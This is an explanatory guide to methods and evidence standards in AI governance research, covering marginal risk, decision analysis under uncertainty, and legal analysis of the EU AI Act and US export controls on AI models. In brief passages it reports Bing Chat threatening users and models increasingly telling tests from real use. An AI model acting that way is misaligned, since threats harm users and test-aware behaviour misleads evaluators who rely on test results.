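# Research methods and quality standards in AI governance research

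## What AI governance researchers produce and for whom

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies handle artificial intelligence and how they could handle it better. Its researchers include lawyers, economists, political scientists and computer scientists, and much of their work reaches readers without going through an academic journal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The paper includes both technical research (computer science, engineering, mathematics) and non-technical research (politics, economics, law, philosophy) under that term.

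### Five kinds of question

Nearly all of this work addresses one or more of five questions: what is the case, what will happen, what the law allows, what can be built, and what should be done. These questions need different methods. For example, researchers need laboratory tests to find out whether a hidden mark in an AI-generated image survives editing, but they need to read statutes to find out whether an agency has the power to demand one.

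Descriptive research mostly means collecting and sorting documents. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Machado and colleagues (2026) recorded each jurisdiction's rules on general-purpose AI. They used a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting material into categories, and asked outside readers to verify the findings for each jurisdiction.

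Forecasters work from trends, models and expert judgement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for the scenarios in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They thought it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

The main method for questions of law is doctrinal analysis, which means working out what the law is from statutes, cases and accepted rules of interpretation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives a small example. Courts in many jurisdictions read a legal term by its ordinary meaning, so a judge may not read "frontier AI" in a regulation as specialists do. Legal researchers also compare institutions. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* describes what each existing model of international body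 does, who has proposed it for AI, and what critics say.

Engineers answer questions about whether something can be built. Policymakers in several countries have taken up watermarking, which places signals in AI output that people cannot perceive but a detector can. Reuel and colleagues consider it unclear whether current methods achieve what those policymakers want, or will keep working as AI improves. Engineers can find out by building watermarking systems and letting people attack them.

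A recommendation draws on answers to the other questions and adds a judgement about what matters. The *Publication Archive* of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) includes an October 2025 policy memo on AI in American schools. The memo proposes that officials assess districts' readiness before distributing funds, tie contracts to student progress, and fit support to each district's capacity.

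| Question | Method that suits it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What is the case? | Collecting and coding documents or events; interviews | Schwab and colleagues on AI rules in twenty jurisdictions |
| What will happen? | Forecasts, scenarios, structured expert judgement | Bengio and colleagues on AI capabilities by 2030 |
| What does the law allow? | Doctrinal analysis | Institute for Law & AI on how courts may read "frontier AI" |
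| What can be built? | Prototypes and attacks on them | Reuel and colleagues on the open question of watermarks |
| What should be done? | Comparing options against stated goals | FAS on AI funding for schools |

Many projects combine more than one kind of work. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) combines a count of what federal documents cover with a Delphi study, in which experts give judgements in rounds and may revise them after seeing the group's anonymous answers. Comparing the two shows where the documents' coverage differs from the experts' concerns. The comparison is only as reliable as the weaker of the two parts, so readers have to check both.

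### Who does the work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew contributors from a fair cross-section of the field. Its writers came from universities such as Oxford and Stanford, think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment, the French national institute Inria, and small research nonprofits. Two writers listed no institution. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shared the secretariat with the Canadian institute Mila. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commented on drafts.

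University researchers write largely for other researchers and must satisfy journals. Think tanks write for officials. Governments fund research centres and run their own. The 80,000 Hours career guide *AI policy and strategy research* lists one government centre, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests leading models for national security risks. Advocacy groups such as the Secure AI Project press for particular laws. AI companies also employ governance researchers, who may have real influence on how their employer approaches risk. Anyone can start a blog, and 80,000 Hours recommends that beginners do so to get comments.

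An organization's label is not a reliable indication of the work it does. The same guide lists the Center for AI Safety under "research nonprofits" but describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy. Brookings' *The Fifth Estate* (2016) cites scholars who say that think tanks differ in the constituencies they serve and in how they balance research against advocacy.

### What they produce

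The same research often appears in several forms. Reuel and colleagues put their paper online in July 2024, and the peer-reviewed version is dated 2025. The full paper is for engineers and research funders, and an appendix condenses it into a two-page policy brief for officials who have only ten minutes to read.

Think Tank Lab's *Cheatsheet* (2025) ranks such formats by effort: low to medium for a memo, medium for a policy brief, and high for a working paper or full study. The names are only a rough guide to a document's length and form. The definition in USC Libraries' *Organizing Your Social Sciences Research Assignments* allows a policy memo to run from one page to more than twenty-five. The AI Now Institute's *Policy Brief Archives* include the testimony that its senior fellow Katie Wells gave to a US House subcommittee in June 2026.

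Long reports vary just as much. Bengio and colleagues took a year from the start of planning to publication, and their reference list begins on page 157. The United Nations (2026) released the preliminary report of its forty-member scientific panel on AI on 1 July 2026. The members' term began on 12 February, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, so the panel took less than five months. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* gives the report's length as 59 pages.

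Shorter formats vary with the institution they are written for. In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes briefings called POSTnotes. According to its *How to Write a Policy Briefing* (2020), each one draws on a literature review and interviews with tens of experts and stakeholders. w4mp's *Have you looked at POST's publications recently?* explains that POST often writes them before anyone asks, so that parliamentarians know about an issue before it tops the agenda. In the United States, FAS's Day One Project invites ideas from outside government and helps the people with the best ones turn them into memos for federal officials.

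Testimony is more formal. Under House rules, witnesses from outside government must disclose recent federal grants and contracts, and each committee member may question them for five minutes (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015).

The difficulty with consultations is that anyone can respond. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) asked the public what the US government's AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD, the federal office that collected the answers, posted 10,068 of them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that planned to reply, published ten recommendations and advice for other commenters on its own *Request for Information* page before the deadline.

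| Output | Typical length | Time to produce | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Set by the journal | Months to years, including review | Researchers |
| Preprint | As for an article | Ready when the authors are | Researchers, and others who cannot wait for review |
| Long report | 59 pages for the United Nations panel; over 150 for Bengio and colleagues | Five months to a year | Governments, advisers, specialists |
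| Dataset | Twenty jurisdictions for Schwab and colleagues | One summer in that case | Analysts, other researchers |
| Brief | Four pages for a POSTnote | About three months at POST | Legislators and their staff |
| Memo | Two to three pages, under 1,000 words, at the Day One Project | 10–15 hours of exchanges with editors over a couple of months | Officials who could act on it |
| Testimony | A written statement and a brief oral summary | Written text often due 24–48 hours before the hearing | Committee members and staff |
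| Consultation response | At most 15 pages for the AI Action Plan | 37 days from notice to deadline | The agency that asked |

### Words for judging the work

A measure is valid if it captures what people say it captures. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and defined them by a fixed speed, 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade because ordinary machines kept getting faster, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts in its review of concepts. Anyone could measure a machine's speed correctly, but the threshold no longer identified the machines that mattered for export controls.

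The measured size of AI governance research depends on how the field is defined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) defines it as technical and applied work on safety and reliability, and examines 1,178 such papers drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities. That count may be sound for this definition, but it excludes all law articles and policy memos, which Reuel and colleagues' definition includes.

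Reliability means that a second measurement, or a second person, gives the same result. For *Responsible AI* (2026), a literature review, researchers cut 3,003 database records to 88 studies and reported a kappa of 0.81 for the screening of titles and abstracts. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

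Suppose two screeners each reject 85 per cent of titles. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 74.5 per cent (0.85 × 0.85 plus 0.15 × 0.15). If they actually agree on 95 per cent, kappa is (0.95 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.80. A high kappa does not show that the screening is valid, because two screeners who apply the same mistaken rule will also agree.

Grey literature consists of reports, briefs and working papers that organisations publish outside academic journals and conferences. Brandeis Library lists issue briefs, policy papers, case studies and technical reports as examples, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also qualifies. Anyone who surveys the field has to decide whether to include such material. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of work on AI systems that act with some independence, included only peer-reviewed publications for the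 sake of rigour. In AI governance, that filter also excludes many of the documents that officials read.

A preprint, such as the July 2024 version of *Open Problems*, is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review. Much AI research first appears on the preprint server arXiv. 404 Media reported that arXiv's computer science section had stopped accepting review articles and position papers without peer review after receiving many low-effort, AI-generated submissions. These are two of the forms that governance researchers use most, and they must now pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors can post them in that section.

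In the strict sense, peer review means that a journal or conference chooses outside experts to assess a work and can reject it. Reuel and colleagues' paper went through this process. Organisations often use the term more loosely. POST puts its briefings through internal and external peer review, with outside experts doing the external part, but it publishes the briefings itself, so no journal or conference can reject them. Outside experts, government nominees and companies all read drafts of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the writers took up comments "where appropriate" and had full discretion over the text. Internal review, in which the publishing organisation arranges the assessment and may pick readers from inside or outside its own staff, can be thorough, but no outsider has the power to reject the work.

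### Research and advocacy

Research differs from advocacy in that evidence can change the conclusion, whereas an advocate already has a conclusion and wants somebody to act on it. Some bodies take care to keep the two separate. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the co-chairs of the UN panel issued a personal message separately from the panel's report. Even the panel's separation is weak, however, since the press release announcing the report quotes one co-chair, Maria Ressa, warning that on its present course humanity will fail to realise AI's promised gains.

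A single document can easily be both. In the FAS memo on schools, how much districts differ in their capacity to use AI is a matter of fact, but the recommendation that officials assess readiness before they hand out money follows only for someone who minds waste more than delay. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, catalogues about 400 research questions. Many are open questions that a sceptic could usefully answer, but the team chose which to include based on its aim, stated in the title, of avoiding extinction.

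None of this makes such work suspect. Cast From Clay's *What is a think tank* cites a 2019 survey in which more than half of the British MPs questioned agreed that think tanks "have a duty to set out their vision of society". Cast From Clay is a communications consultancy, so the finding suits its business, but readers plausibly forgive an open point of view more readily than a hidden one. Funding raises the same issue more sharply. Readers need to identify where a paper moves from evidence to preference.

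### The field in 2023 and since

A useful map of the field is the Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review that Maas (2023) completed in November of that year. Its subject is the governance of present and future AI systems with very large effects on society, and Maas defines the field as the "study and shaping" of the relevant norms, laws and institutions, so that advocacy is part of it from the start. The review sorts the literature into three lines of work:

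- Problem-clarifying research covers the technology and its risks, who is likely to develop it, and the conditions under which anyone could govern it.
- Option-identifying research covers the actors who matter, the levers each of them holds, and how others might influence them.
- Prescriptive work sets priorities and proposes policies, from licensing regimes to new international bodies.

Maas found more organised literature on the character of the problem than on concrete proposals. Maas's review covers journal articles, books, reports and web forums, but mostly leaves out unpublished work, which Maas considers a significant part of the field. Maas estimates that it captures at best about 70 per cent of the research on many of these questions.

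That map has no separate division for what can be built, but Reuel and colleagues supplied one the following year. They arranged the open technical problems in a grid, with capacities such as verification and security along one side and targets such as data, computing hardware and models along the other. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), which screened titles and abstracts from 2018 to April 2026, describes rapid but uneven progress in technical AI governance. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of the field, also finds a steep rise in the number of papers, and criticizes legal and ethical scholarship for rarely engaging with empirical methods for evaluating AI systems. A newer kind of product is the report in which a large group of scientists tells governments what the evidence supports. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025,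 and the UN panel's preliminary report appeared eighteen months later.

It is harder to establish whether this output does any good. The 80,000 Hours guide to the field reports that several experts warn a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Results take a long time. When a government does adopt a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a given study made a difference, or even whether the policy was good or bad. The guide does not name the experts, so their warning is only informed opinion, though it runs counter to the guide's aim of encouraging people to enter the field.

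The guide's main success story has the same problem. In 2019 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, began studying export controls, data protection and cybersecurity, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI. A few years later they were testifying to Congress on controls for AI hardware, and the centre's founding director went on to advise the president. This is good evidence that the researchers reached people in power, but it doesn't show whether the controls achieved their purpose or whether Washington would have imposed them anyway, which are the questions behind the experts' warning.

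## Deciding how much evidence a recommendation needs

Researchers who plan to recommend a policy should first decide how much evidence the recommendation needs, because that determines which studies are worth doing and when to stop. If they wait until the results arrive, they can easily accept weaker evidence for conclusions they like than for those they don't.

Standards of evidence are less settled in AI governance than in older fields. In health policy, evidence usually means randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, or observational data. Economic policy also relies on theory, for example in macroeconomic forecasts. Health researchers share a system called GRADE for rating how much confidence to place in a body of evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on US AI rules, points out that AI capabilities advance faster than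 evidence of their effects, and that no single body can form an expert consensus.

### A broad standard of evidence

One response is to accept many kinds of evidence and to write policies that produce more. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future large-scale harms from AI. Bommasani and colleagues consider the science of testing AI too immature for policymakers to insist on anything like a clinical trial, so they count historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence, alongside harms already observed. They argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

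The nuclear example is weaker evidence than it seems, because physicists could predict the explosion from a good theory of fission, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a more capable AI model will do. Simulations and analogies can still support a recommendation about AI, but a researcher who relies on one should explain what would make the comparison fail. Bommasani and colleagues do this when they warn that AI companies may not share the motives of the tobacco and oil companies in their historical cases.

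### Marginal risk as a standard

Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond what existing technology already allows. If a chatbot only repeats facts about a virus that anyone can find with a search engine, it adds little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure for studying the misuse of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download:

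1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out, and their resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Judge how easily new defences could offset the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. None of the six alone shows that open models increase the danger, though being incomplete does not make them wrong.

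The procedure can also show that marginal risk is considerable. Kapoor and colleagues found this for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because open models let non-experts produce pictures of particular people and users can easily remove the safeguards. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but Bengio and colleagues have since described growing evidence of attackers using AI in real cyberattacks. Researchers should therefore date any finding of low marginal risk and avoid citing an old one as if it described current models.

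The result also depends on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI companies differ in whether they compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. If each of ten successive models increased risk by 5 per cent over the one before, every developer could truthfully report a small increase, but total risk would have risen by 63 per cent.

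Some companies' safety frameworks go further and let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. An online post titled *Marginal risk is BS* objects that measuring marginal risk lets developers answer only for what they add to a danger that others have already created. This is a good objection to baselines that include other companies' AI models, but it does not apply to a comparison with the world before those models existed. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than total risk.

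Some risks have no baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate what attackers achieve without language models, but it makes an exception for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because these have no equivalent without AI. Kapoor and colleagues add that their procedure cannot account for risks nobody has thought of and does not weigh risks against benefits. Marginal risk is therefore a good standard for claims about misuse if the researcher specifies the baseline and also reports the total risk.

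### How a high bar can mislead

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against requiring strong evidence before regulation. The academic work they mainly criticize is a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, who wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. They make two arguments against setting the standard too high.

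One argument against requiring strong evidence is that the available evidence is biased, so a high bar leads policymakers to neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily catch a language model making openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler associations survive the training meant to remove such statements. And a system may work well until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine missions before it exploded in 1986.

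The Challenger case supports a narrower conclusion than the one Casper and colleagues draw from it. They write that engineers neglected safety warnings because earlier flights had gone well. So there was evidence of danger, but people gave it too little weight. The case is a reason to take warnings seriously even when the record looks clean, but not a reason to act without evidence.

Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations, from testimony on smoking in 1965, a paper against climate action in 1990 and a letter against SB 1047 in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The tobacco companies were wrong because good evidence of harm already existed, and the similar wording of the three passages cannot show whether the same is true of a given AI risk. A researcher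 who meets a demand for more evidence should ask what evidence exists and who is holding it back.

Bommasani and colleagues also tell the story of how tobacco companies drowned out independent research, and they similarly conclude that governments should require openness. Both groups want disclosure, outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harm after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points AI researchers agree on, likewise recommends that policymakers set up developer reporting that generates evidence.

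Casper and colleagues explain why weak evidence can justify such measures. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to require the label. Their fifteen goals for governments are meant to gather evidence whatever the risk turns out to be:

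- National AI institutes would study risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register advanced models and document their basic specifications, internal risk assessments, independent assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing use and shutdown procedures.
- The public would see redacted documents, regulators would see full ones, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
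- Developers would report incidents, whistleblowers would have legal protection, and AI-generated content would carry labels.

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, and Britain and the United States one each.

The weak premise here is that process rules impose little burden. Registering a model is only paperwork, but an independent risk assessment takes skilled staff and access to the model, and a label changes the product. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) note that the recent case for evidence-based AI policy, made by Bommasani and co-authors in *Science* (2025) among others, does not settle how much testing a regulator can legally justify. They apply three conditions from EU law: a required test must give useful information about the risk, no equally effective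 test may be less burdensome, and the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. A model that plainly fails an easy version of a hacking task is unlikely to manage the real task, provided it performs as well as it can on the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so failure on an easy test is less reassuring than it used to be.

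### The evidence dilemma

Some decisions cannot wait for better tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues stress how long early choices last. Engineers designed the internet for a small, trusted community, and its weaknesses persisted even after a student's program spread to 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day in 1988. This history is also a reason for caution, because early regulation can be just as hard to undo.

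The amount of evidence a recommendation needs depends on the consequences of a mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that an AI product causes a certain harm. A rule would prevent the harm completely and cost companies £20 million a year, and a study will establish in a year whether the harm is real. Introducing the rule now would cost companies £20 million over that year whether or not the harm is real. Waiting for the study would avoid that cost but allow a year of damage if the harm is real.

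Suppose the product wrongly refuses people welfare payments. The government can repay them later, so the net loss for the year is £40 million. If the probability of that loss is 10 per cent, the expected cost of waiting is £4 million. Acting would cost £20 million, so officials should wait. Now suppose the product leaks medical records, which nobody can make private again, and the loss is £2 billion. At the same probability, the expected cost of waiting is £200 million, so officials should act. The break-even probability is the cost of acting divided by the loss from waiting, which is 50 per cent for the refused payments and 1 per cent for the leaked records.

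The rule itself may also be hard to reverse. If an unnecessary rule would stay in force for ten years, acting now costs £200 million when the harm is imaginary and still £20 million, for the first year, when it is real. (Later years cost the same either way, since officials who waited would then adopt the rule.)

| | Refused payments (reversible) | Leaked records (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from waiting if the harm is real | £40 million | £2 billion |
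| Expected cost of waiting | £4 million | £200 million |
| Cost of acting, if officials can repeal the rule after a year | £20 million | £20 million |
| Break-even probability | 50% | 1% |
| Expected cost of acting, if an unnecessary rule lasts ten years | £182 million | £182 million |
| Break-even probability | 91% | 9% |

With a lasting rule, the case for acting on the leaks is easily overturned, because officials should wait if the true probability is 8 per cent. The recommendation also needs evidence about how well the remedy works. If a repealable rule prevents only half the harm, the break-even probabilities double to 100 per cent and 2 per cent.

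Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence arrives. Suppose the study cannot go ahead without data that companies hold. Officials would keep bearing an expected cost of £4 million a year from refused payments. A one-off reporting duty that cost £2 million and settled the question would cut this to £2 million a year, because officials would then pay for the £20 million rule only if the harm was real. This is why rules that gather evidence can be worthwhile, provided they produce data that answers the question.

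### What critics will accept as evidence

The probability is the weak point of any such calculation. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who base their probabilities on intuition. Its main examples are predictions that AI will soon match human abilities in general. Some of these rest on stories, which a writer can end in any way. Others rest on ad hoc models, and the post cites a saying that a skilled Excel user can justify any decision. The post also objects to using evidence for one thing as evidence for another, as when forecasters cite a prediction about "artificial general intelligence" that defines the term so that a narrower system could qualify. It also criticises the evidence dilemma as rhetoric that excuses action on limited evidence.

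One commenter replied that sceptics of AI progress rarely give neutral criteria for what counts as evidence, and that many imply work without peer review does not count, even though peer-reviewed studies have often failed to replicate. The commenter added that keeping things as they are is also a decision and may have no better evidence behind it. The post's writer answered that results should withstand wide scrutiny and replication, whether or not they were peer reviewed first, and that the money could instead go to causes with proven benefits.

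When pressed, this critic did give a criterion, replication, but it suits some claims better than others. Another laboratory can repeat a test of what a model does today, but a forecast of a new kind of disaster would fail however well reasoned it was, because nobody can replicate an event that has not happened. The commenter is also right that stronger evidence for one cause does not show that it does more good than another. Researchers can avoid much of this quarrel by stating beforehand what evidence would support each claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that, where possible, assessors set their evidence standards before testing.

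### Whether the underlying science holds up

Governance researchers often build on experiments they did not run. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that weak standards in AI research leave policymakers unable to tell real findings from noise, and make it easier for companies to steer regulation. They call a result replicable if another team gets it with the same set-up, and reproducible if another team gets it with a changed method or different data. Reproducibility matters more for policy, because a rule has to work outside the conditions of the original experiment.

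Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams's main precedent is a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked high debt to slow growth. Governments cited such findings to support austerity, but a later team found missing data and errors in the calculations, and no common trend across rich countries. How much damage the paper did is less clear. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention the argument that it supported a European treaty limiting public debt to 60 per cent of national income, but that limit dates from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

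The direct evidence about AI is thinner. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams show that computing publications rose by 72 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with at most 34 per cent in six other fields, but fast growth does not prove low quality. They also count how many papers at a leading AI conference mention GitHub, a code-sharing site, but acknowledge that this is only a rough proxy for whether others could repeat the work.

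Their remedies are still sensible. Researchers would register their hypotheses before an experiment, use larger samples and publish negative results. Publishing negative results is relevant to the claim that existing evidence understates AI's harms. If journals prefer positive results, the literature will exaggerate what AI can do, which can inflate estimates of both danger and benefit.

A lawyer or political scientist usually cannot rerun an AI experiment, but can check whether another team has done so and whether the code and data are public. They can also halve the effect reported in a key AI study and see whether the recommendation still holds. Halving is a useful test because when psychologists repeated 100 published studies, the effects were on average half the original size, and only 36 per cent of the repeats gave a significant result in the same direction.

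### Matching the recommendation to its support

A recommendation should commit people to no more than its weakest essential claim can support. The essential claims include that the harm is real, that AI adds to it, and that the remedy works. The weakest claim sets the limit because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out, an average score can hide a serious gap behind strong evidence on something else.

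| Support for the weakest essential claim | What the researcher can recommend |
|---|---|
| A plausible mechanism, an analogy or a contested forecast | Research, monitoring and reporting duties |
| One sound study, or several that point the same way with known gaps | A pilot, or a rule with an expiry date |
| Independent studies that agree, using different methods or data | A lasting rule with substantial costs |

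The consequences of error can justify moving down a row. If waiting risks severe and irreversible harm and officials can easily repeal the measure, a researcher may recommend an expiring rule based on a contested forecast. The researcher should then state that the case depends on the stakes, give the probability it assumes, and name the finding that would lead them to withdraw the recommendation.

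## Analysing laws and institutions

Many recommendations depend on a legal claim, such as that an agency already has the power to do what the researcher proposes. Doctrinal analysis tests such claims, and a careful analyst takes it in six steps:

1. Frame a question that has an answer, naming the jurisdiction, the actor, the facts and the date.
2. Find the binding text in its current version.
3. Read the definitions and exceptions before deciding what the main rule means.
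4. Look at court decisions and official guidance.
5. State the best argument for the opposite answer.
6. Say how confident the conclusion is and what would change it.

### A worked example from the EU AI Act

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose AI model with 9×10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that researchers count to measure training compute. Whether the provider owes the EU's further duties for models "with systemic risk" in December 2026 is a better question than whether the EU regulates the model. The answer to the second question is yes for any general-purpose model, because every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the further duties, which are to notify the Commission, assess and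 reduce risks, and report incidents.

The answer starts with Article 51 of the Act. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed parts of the Act in July 2026, so older copies may be wrong. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026. The site labels passages the amendment added or changed, and Article 51 has no such label, so the amendment did not change it. The page also has a plain-language summary, but the Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

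Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if technical evaluation shows "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Unless someone shows otherwise, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The company's model is 10 per cent below this threshold, so the presumption does not apply.

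The provider of a model below the threshold may still have further duties, because the presumption applies only above the threshold and the condition about capabilities contains no number. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks). Before designating such a model, the Commission must consider a list of criteria. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces them, beginning with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute.

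Because the threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, the total will cross the line if the company trains the model further with slightly more than 1×10^24 additional FLOP. An upward correction of 12 per cent to the company's figure would also take the total over the line, and outsiders' estimates of training compute can easily be off by that much.

| | Model at 9×10^24 FLOP | Model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP |
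|---|---|---|
| Starting position | No presumption | The Act presumes high-impact capabilities |
| Duty to notify the Commission | Only if the model has high-impact capabilities anyway | Yes, within two weeks |
| How the position can change | The Commission can designate the model | The provider can contest the classification |
| If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 | No change | The presumption no longer applies |

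The two-week deadline comes from Article 52, which is reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. To contest a systemic-risk classification, a provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. Our company has nothing to rebut unless its total exceeds the threshold.

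The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and notes that the Act has no automatic formula for updates. The Commission could instead lower the threshold, since Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason for a change, and these let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

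Under the EU AI Act, a provider can have duties before the Commission acts even if its model is below the numerical threshold. The strongest contrary reading is that legislators chose a number to give companies certainty, so such a provider may do nothing until then. The EU Court of Justice interprets a provision by its wording, objectives and context, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). All three count against the contrary reading. In the wording, the capability condition stands on its own. The Act's objective is to address dangerous capabilities. The context includes Article 52, which requires providers to notify the Commission when a model meets the capability condition, whether or not it exceeds the threshold.

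An honest conclusion gives a separate level of confidence for each part. If the compute figure is right, the presumption almost certainly does not apply. The provider very likely must notify the Commission if it knows that the model matches the most advanced ones. Whether the model does match them has to be tested, though Ansari reports that the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, which makes a match less likely each year. The text gives no basis for predicting whether the Commission would designate the model.

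### Unsettled law: the export controls on Anthropic

Article 51 addresses AI models directly, but in June 2026 American lawyers had to apply export rules that regulators had written for other technology. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could access two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the move unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

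The first analysts had to work without the binding text, a letter that had not yet been published. Three days after the order, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) correctly named the likely statute, the Export Control Reform Act, but pointed to the department's powers over weapons of mass destruction. The letter, which Bloomberg published the next day, cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. That mismatch is one of the main weaknesses in the government's case, and analysts could not have found it without the letter.

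Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is a good example of how to analyse unsettled law. It narrows the dispute to the meaning of "release". Under US export rules, a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau explained that merely seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one. On this reading, using a model is not an export.

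According to the essay, the government's best reply is that access may transfer the technology after all, because a foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay responds that the rules on releases to foreign persons exclude object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It argues that if the possibility of extraction doesn't matter for object code, it should not matter for AI models.

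This answer is weaker than the rest of the essay. Regulators expressly excluded object code but have made no such exception for access to AI models. The essay also treats distillation as only a possibility, though it reports Anthropic's warnings that foreign laboratories have already done it.

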